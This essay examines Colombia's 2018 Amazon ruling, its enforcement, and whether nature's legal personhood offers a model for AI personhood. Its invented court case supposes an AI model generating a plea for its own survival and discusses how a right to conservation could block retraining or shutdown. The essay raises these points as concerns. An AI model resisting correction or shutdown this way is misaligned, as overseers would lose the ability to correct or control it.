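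Changes of government also matter. Duque's administration replaced a fixed national deforestation target with a less ambitious variable one. Gustavo Petro's government, which took office in 2022, adopted a containment plan that combined agreements with communities, criminal investigations and security deployments. The Ministerio de Ambiente y Desarrollo Sostenible (2025) reported that about 11,800 families had joined its conservation payments programme. One scheme in the Amazon paid each family 900,000 pesos a month.

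Clearing in the Amazon was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2024, although the ministry had cited a 33% drop in the first quarter as evidence that its policies were working. The government's claim of a 31% national reduction depends on measuring from 2021, when deforestation was high.

The ruling may have kept some forest standing, but a comparison with the rest of Colombia, where the orders did not apply, can't establish this either, because the result depends on the starting year. Between 2017 and 2025, clearing fell by 46% in the Amazon and by 45% elsewhere. From 2018 to 2025, it fell by 44% in the Amazon and by 29% elsewhere. From 2016 to 2025, it rose in the Amazon and fell by 61% elsewhere.

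### Richardson and Bustos's comparison with the Atrato

Richardson and Bustos concluded that neither ruling had brought justice to people and nature. Along the Atrato, illegal mining and armed conflict continued, and attackers killed some community leaders. The state gave bulletproof vests to people under threat, but the weight of a vest could drown someone travelling by river. The state did make some progress. Its science agency awarded $3 million to begin the court-ordered studies of contamination and health, and the environment ministry began to communicate better with the river's guardians.

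They nevertheless consider the Atrato ruling a promising model and call the Amazon ruling, as the state has implemented it, a "threat multiplier". The Atrato judgment recognised that many illegal miners had no other work, called for the recovery of traditional livelihoods and gave communities a role in decisions. The Amazon judgment left its interpretation to the authorities, who chose to make arrests.

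This preference is based more on the design of the two rulings than on their results, since both had largely failed in practice. The study also cannot separate the effects of a ruling from those of the conflict around it. Bustos's role in the case is a reason for caution, but the harshest finding is that enforcing a ruling she helped to win harmed poor farmers, which one would not expect a plaintiff defending her victory to conclude.

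### Communities outside the case

Although the ruling gave the people of the forest no duties, they bore much of its burden. A researcher told Richardson and Bustos in an interview that the plaintiffs knew how climate change would affect them but had no previous contact with the Indigenous communities and farmers whom the ruling would affect. A few Indigenous associations supported the lawsuit, but their support did not give the region's many peoples a say in its remedies.

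The Baccas partly blame the ruling's design for the failure. The court worked through municipalities and regional environmental agencies, but in much of the Amazon Indigenous governments are the effective authority. More than 52 Indigenous peoples live there, with their own systems of government. In October 2023 a delegation of Andoke, Nonuya, Muinane and Uitoto people travelled from the middle Caquetá River to the tribunal in Bogotá. They demanded a role in designing and monitoring the measures, access to information, and respect for their right to free, prior and informed consent. Bustos sees a wider pattern in the Americas, where remedies based on nature's rights have at times harmed Indigenous land tenure and participation.

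The ruling's defenders can reply that it gave the delegation somewhere to take its demands. Richardson and Bustos themselves list more "channels to hold government accountable" among the changes since 2018. Without the ruling, ministries would not have had to explain their inaction at ten days of public hearings. When OPIAC, an organisation of Indigenous peoples of the Colombian Amazon, made a submission, the tribunal ordered the authorities to adapt their measures to specially protected communities.

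This is a real benefit, but it came late. A hearing lets a community object after officials have drafted a plan or soldiers have made an arrest. The Baccas want Indigenous authorities to share in making the decisions, and neither the ruling nor the later hearings gave them that power.

### Whether the forest's own rights made a difference

The hearings, the committees, the contempt finding and the environment ministry's 2019 guidance all served to enforce the Supreme Court's orders. Those orders did not depend on the forest's status as a subject of rights.

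The 2023 delegation invoked the Amazon's status as a subject of rights. But participation, information and consent are rights of peoples, and a court could uphold them without treating the forest as a rights holder. Later courts have cited the ruling when recognising other ecosystems as rights holders, which shows its influence as a precedent but is not evidence of additional protection for the Amazon.

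Lawful clearing is a better test of whether the forest's rights make a difference. A licensed oil project might destroy habitat without harming any person seriously enough to support a tutela. If the forest has its own rights, a judge has a reason to examine the project anyway. Ecuador's Constitutional Court did something similar in the Los Cedros case.

Richardson and Bustos found that recognizing the Colombian Amazon as a subject of rights had not led to any review of legal extractive projects there. Hardly any public data existed on legal deforestation, and agencies denied requests to measure its effects. At the 2019 hearings, an environment ministry representative accepted that companies cause damage but maintained that the permit system controls it.

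The Atrato's follow-up committee went further. It recommended a review of how all legal development affects the river basin and its residents, and began work on treating the river as a victim that could seek restitution through the criminal courts. The Amazon has no guardian assigned to press for these measures.

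## How are such rulings used in arguments about AI, and does the comparison hold?

Writers on AI often argue from the legal status of rivers and ecosystems, but they seem to cite the Amazon ruling rarely. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) names the Whanganui, the Ganges and Ecuador's ecosystem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) builds a proposal on the Whanganui. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) criticises the use of rivers as a model, using the examples of the Whanganui, the Atrato and Quebec's Magpie River. The preference for the Whanganui makes sense because the Whanganui Act sets out who speaks for the river and with what powers, whereas the Amazon ruling named no guardian and so offers little to copy.

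The law professor Alexandra Huneeus (2018) is an exception. Her Scientific American article, *Beyond the "Human" in Human Rights*, opens with the 25 young plaintiffs and the forest's rights, then turns to a European Parliament proposal to make robots "electronic persons". Even she partly confuses the two Colombian rulings. The article places the Atrato in the Amazon, and her introduction to a journal symposium, *Human Rights and the Future of Being Human*, gives the Atrato ruling's number but the Amazon ruling's date.

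In Colombia, law students have begun to ask whether AI could be a "subject of rights". A Bogotá thesis, *Inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2026), raises the question in its subtitle.

### What the law can do and what it should do

The simplest argument is that nothing in the idea of legal status prevents courts and parliaments from giving it to an AI system, since they have already given it to things that cannot think, speak or pay. The Indian judges who gave the Ganges legal status came close to saying this. They reasoned that the law can make any entity, even an object, a legal person if society needs it to.

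Christopher Stone's 1972 article on trees is a common starting point in arguments about AI too. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) lists many later writers on the moral consideration of artificial entities who cite it. Stone himself briefly discussed artificial entities in 1987, though he was more interested in liability for what they do than in their rights.

Chesterman, who teaches law in Singapore, accepts that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but he denies that any must and thinks that for now none should. He separates instrumental grounds, which concern the usefulness of personhood to others, from inherent grounds, which concern what the entity itself deserves. Companies, for example, have a separate legal personality on instrumental grounds, because it makes trade easier.

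In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status under which the most advanced robots would be responsible for damage they cause. Chesterman's main worry about instrumental arguments for AI personhood is that companies would use it to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. AI also doesn't need personhood to take part in business, because American law already upholds contracts that software makes on someone's behalf without treating the software as a party. Against the inherent case for personhood, he argues that no AI system has yet given evidence of consciousness.

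Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a case that ordinary liability would handle badly. Someone builds an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. The owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm, with nobody left to sue. Leibo and colleagues point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owners are out of reach. A court could similarly seize the agent's funds or stop its software.

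Alexander and colleagues read the same law differently. On their reading, a court that proceeds against a ship or cargo gains authority over property whose owner is absent or unknown, without giving the ship any standing of its own. If they are right, a court could also seize an ownerless AI agent's money without making the agent a person. The maritime example would then be a good argument for allowing such seizures, but only a weak argument for AI personhood.

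The Amazon ruling gives little support to either side of this dispute. The European proposal was meant to make robots responsible for damage, whereas Colombia's Supreme Court gave the forest rights and no duties. Huneeus notes that an investor might want a robot to carry legal liability so that she does not have to, while activists might want a forest to hold rights so that an oil company faces one more obstacle. The ruling is a precedent only for what the activists want. It shows that a court can declare something nonhuman worthy of protection, which Chesterman never disputed.

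### River guardianship as a design for AI

Leibo and colleagues use nature's legal status more ambitiously. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community can take apart and reassemble. The political economist Elinor Ostrom had shown that property works this way. A farmer, for example, can have the right to graze animals on a field but not the right to sell it. An AI system might likewise be able to make contracts and face sanctions without being able to vote. On this view, the community asks which obligations would be useful to assign, and doesn't have to establish whether the system is conscious.

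Leibo and colleagues use the ship as a model for duties that an AI system owes to others, and the Whanganui River as a model for duties owed to the system. The Whanganui Act does not depend on the river being conscious. In Māori thought, as they describe it, the river is an ancestor that has sustained the people and shaped who they are, and the people owe it care in return.

In one hypothetical example, a family talks for decades with an AI trained on a dead matriarch's diaries, messages and videos. In another, an AI preserves a small community's language and history and teaches its children for generations. The descendants might come to see this "elder" as an ancestor and accept a duty to look after it.

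Alexander and colleagues think this is a misreading of the river cases. In their view, the legal person is always an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, never the river itself, much as a company is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning a business. Parliament could abolish the organisation and the river would still be there. If lawmakers copied the arrangement for AI, they would create a body of humans with powers over an AI system, and the system would remain an object with no control over the body that acts in its name.

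This does no harm to a river, they argue, because a river asks for nothing. Nobody wants to marry it, put it in charge of a business or free it from slavery. People may want to do all of these things with a humanlike AI system, and the system may ask for them. The river's guardians also had a tie to it long before the law recognised one. That history explains many of their powers, and a new technology has no such history.

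They add that a government can take back any status it creates this way. Courts can dissolve a company and legislators can change its rights, which is acceptable for a company but not for a being with a right to freedom. They therefore object to the river model partly because it might give AI too little. They would keep today's systems as objects, but tentatively suggest that some future systems might fit best in the same category as human beings, where the law recognises a person who already exists. They defend this as the way to keep the law consistent, and do not assume that such systems would be sentient.

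The example of the imagined elder answers the complaint about history because it assumes generations of shared life. But nobody designed the Whanganui to make people love it, whereas companies can design companion AIs to build emotional bonds and then exploit them, as Leibo and colleagues themselves warn. If attachment can earn a product legal protection, its maker has a reason to manufacture attachment, and a court would need a way to distinguish manufactured attachment from the kind people feel for a river. The river cases offer no test for this because the problem never came up.

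Leibo and colleagues would presumably answer the other complaint, that an AI system might ask for things, by saying that a community need not grant every request. That is consistent with their theory, but it also means that the system's interests, if it has any, count only as far as the community finds it useful to count them. Someone who suspects that an AI system can suffer will find this unsatisfactory, and Leibo and colleagues set the question aside without offering that person an argument.

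The Amazon fits neither account well. The Supreme Court created no organisation, so on Alexander and colleagues' view it is hard to say what the legal person would be. There was also no guardianship relationship of the kind Leibo and colleagues admire, because the plaintiffs came from the cities. Richardson and Bustos describe both Colombian recognitions as remedies for human rights violations. This seems the best description of what the Amazon received, which was an instruction to officials about how to treat the forest.

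A court or legislature could issue that kind of instruction about a machine. Chesterman suggests that laws against wantonly destroying "social robots", which are built to keep people company, could protect human feelings, as some cruelty laws do. Such a law would protect the robot without making it a person.

### The widening circle

In *First Rivers, then Mountains, and Now the Amazon. Do "Things" Have Rights?*, Palacio and Herrera (2018) make a third argument, defending the Amazon's status on historical grounds. Palacio is a former judge of Colombia's Constitutional Court and Supreme Court, and Herrera is a former clerk of the Constitutional Court. They argue that in 1518, and at every hundred-year interval up to 1918, most people would have said that women, Indigenous people and people of African descent were not persons. Yet the law recognized companies as persons, which can defend their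 reputation and demand due process. Palacio and Herrera see forests and rivers as the next step.

Such rulings do not mention AI, but their argument is easy to extend to it. The Amazon became a subject of rights without being able to reason or feel, so an AI system should not be excluded merely because it may lack those abilities.

Chesterman agrees that legal personhood has tended to expand and has rarely contracted. He objects to including AI in the same history as enslaved people, because the comparison risks trivialising what those people won. He argues that past expansions grew out of empathy, the capacity to imagine another being's suffering and agency, and that machines only simulate suffering.

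His explanation works for the abolition of slavery, but he also applies it to rivers and forests, where it works badly. Imagining what a river suffers is no easier than imagining what a machine suffers, so something other than empathy must have led to the forest's recognition as a subject of rights.

The judges in the Amazon ruling based the forest's rights on the view that nature is a living entity and on how much people need the forest. An AI model is not alive, and its users do not depend on it as they depend on water.

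Supporters of AI rights could reply that dependence on AI is growing, and that hospitals or banks may soon be unable to work without it. But hospitals already cannot work without electricity, and nobody concludes that the power grid should have rights.

The other reply comes from environmental philosophy. Biocentrism gives moral weight to individual living things, while ecocentrism gives it to whole ecosystems, including their water and rock. *The History of AI Rights Research* quotes an argument that only ecocentrism could extend moral consideration to "inorganic non-living entities such as intelligent machines". But a riverbed matters to an ecocentrist because it is part of a system that sustains life, and a data centre would qualify only if the same were true of it. Paul Taylor, a leading biocentrist, rejected moral consideration for the machines of his day but recommended an open mind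 about later ones.

The circle of rights holders has also not widened steadily. *The Rights of Rivers and Forests and Apex Court Dynamics in Colombia* (2018) notes that Luis Armando Tolosa, who wrote the Amazon decision, was already known for granting habeas corpus, an order against unlawful detention, to a spectacled bear. He did so in 2017, but the Supreme Court reversed the order within weeks, and in January 2020 the Constitutional Court also ruled against the bear, Chucho. In New York, judges refused habeas corpus to the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko. They acknowledged the animals' intelligence but reasoned that whoever holds rights must also be able to bear duties. Critics replied that infants have rights even though they cannot bear duties.

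The forest, which feels nothing, gained a status that a bear lost and two chimpanzees failed to obtain, though all three animals can feel. The courts were therefore not basing their decisions on moral status, meaning whether something matters for its own sake. This weakens the case for using the Amazon ruling on behalf of a sentient AI. If an AI system did have experiences, they would be the reason to protect it, and the closest precedents would be the animal cases, which mostly failed.

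### The Amazon ruling applied to an AI model

The following case is invented and does not come from the writers above. Suppose Colombia's public health service has for years relied on one AI model to help people who cannot speak to communicate. The service announces that it will stop using the model and that the company behind it will delete it. Several patients bring a tutela and ask the judge to follow the Amazon ruling step by step.

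The patients' fundamental rights to health and dignity are at risk, and their claim is in some ways stronger than that of the Amazon plaintiffs. They would lose something definite on a known date, whereas the young people of 2018 feared harm decades away. The judge could order the service to keep the patients able to communicate, but a newer model that worked equally well would satisfy that order and leave them with no claim to the old one. The Amazon has no such replacement, because nothing else could supply the rain that feeds the *páramos* within the plaintiffs' lifetimes.

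Suppose the judge goes further and declares the model a subject of rights, with the forest's four entitlements. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Storing them on a disk is cheap, but it is unclear whether a stored model that nobody runs has been conserved. Maintenance is even harder to apply, because engineers maintain software by changing it, whereas people maintain a forest largely by leaving its cycles alone. Alexander and colleagues point out that nobody knows when an updated model is the same individual that has learned something and when it is a new one.

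A cleared forest may partly recover over decades, whereas a deleted AI model can be restored exactly if somebody kept a copy. Without a copy, retraining would probably produce a somewhat different model.

Unlike a forest, an AI system can be copied, and a company may be running thousands of copies at once. A judge would have to decide whether each copy holds the rights or all of them share one set, and whether shutting down a single copy injures anyone. There is only one Amazon, so the ruling offers no guidance on these questions, though a legislature could settle them by statute.

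The Supreme Court placed the duties to protect the Amazon on the state and its territorial bodies. If a judge gave an AI model a similar right to conservation, the duties would fall on the company that owns it, possibly a foreign one, which would have to preserve its own product and perhaps pay for running it. This could also be dangerous. If the model began to give harmful advice, the company ought to retrain it or switch it off, and the right to conservation would obstruct that. Chesterman's discussion of more capable systems centres on whether humans could still contain or deactivate them, a concern that does not arise with the Amazon.

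The patients can sue for themselves, as the young plaintiffs did, but suing on behalf of the model is harder. Unlike a forest, the model could generate text that names a representative and pleads for its survival. But the company could have trained it to produce that plea, or to accept deletion calmly, so a judge would learn little from either response. The company would be the obvious guardian because it knows the model best, although it also has the largest conflict of interest.

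Suppose an AI model garbles a patient's words and a doctor gives the wrong drug. The Supreme Court did not have to consider this kind of problem, because it makes no sense to accuse a forest of negligence. Existing law looks for a responsible person or company behind the machine. Alexander and colleagues describe American lawsuits over Toyota and Tesla cars in which blame had to be divided among drivers, manufacturers and others in the supply chain. If the model were liable instead, the patient would have a claim against a defendant that owns nothing. A legislature could require the model to carry insurance or hold assets, but that solution would draw on company law rather than the Amazon ruling.

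Only the part of the ruling about human beings transfers easily to AI. The patients could obtain everything they need through their own rights, just as the Amazon orders rested on the plaintiffs' rights. Recognising the model as a subject of rights would raise unanswered questions without helping the patients further.

### Laws that refuse personhood to both

Some opponents accept the comparison between nature and AI but use it to argue against personhood for nature. *Ríos y robots* argues that personhood for nature reserves provides a logical basis that makes AI harder to regulate, and that the law should therefore move away from such personhood. This follows only if a court that has recognised a forest's rights has no principled reason to refuse them to a machine. The Colombian courts have such a reason, because they based their rulings on life and on human dependence on nature. The Indian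 judges' reasoning about the Ganges is more exposed to the objection because it could cover any object that society finds it useful to recognise.

Several American legislators have acted on a similar worry. Section 5-346 of the Idaho Code, passed in 2022, denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects in a single provision. Utah followed in 2024 with H.B. 249, which also covers bodies of water, land, plants and animals. Alexander and colleagues cite it as a recent example of a law stating that AI systems are not persons. Ohio's H.B. 469 dealt only with AI. As introduced in 2025, it declared AI systems nonsentient and barred them from legal personhood and marriage.

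Among the options for governments, Chesterman lists a law that would reserve legal personality for human beings and their institutions and prevent what he calls "judicial drift". The Amazon ruling is a fair example of such drift, since the judges recognised the forest as a subject of rights without anyone asking them to.

The Idaho and Utah lists deny personhood to both AI and natural features, but the two questions are largely unrelated. Refusing personhood to AI keeps responsibility for harm with the people who build and use it. Refusing it to a lake serves no such purpose, and it closes off one way of bringing pollution to court. A statute like Idaho's would have prevented Colombia's Supreme Court from recognising the Amazon as a subject of rights, but it would not have affected the court's orders against deforestation.
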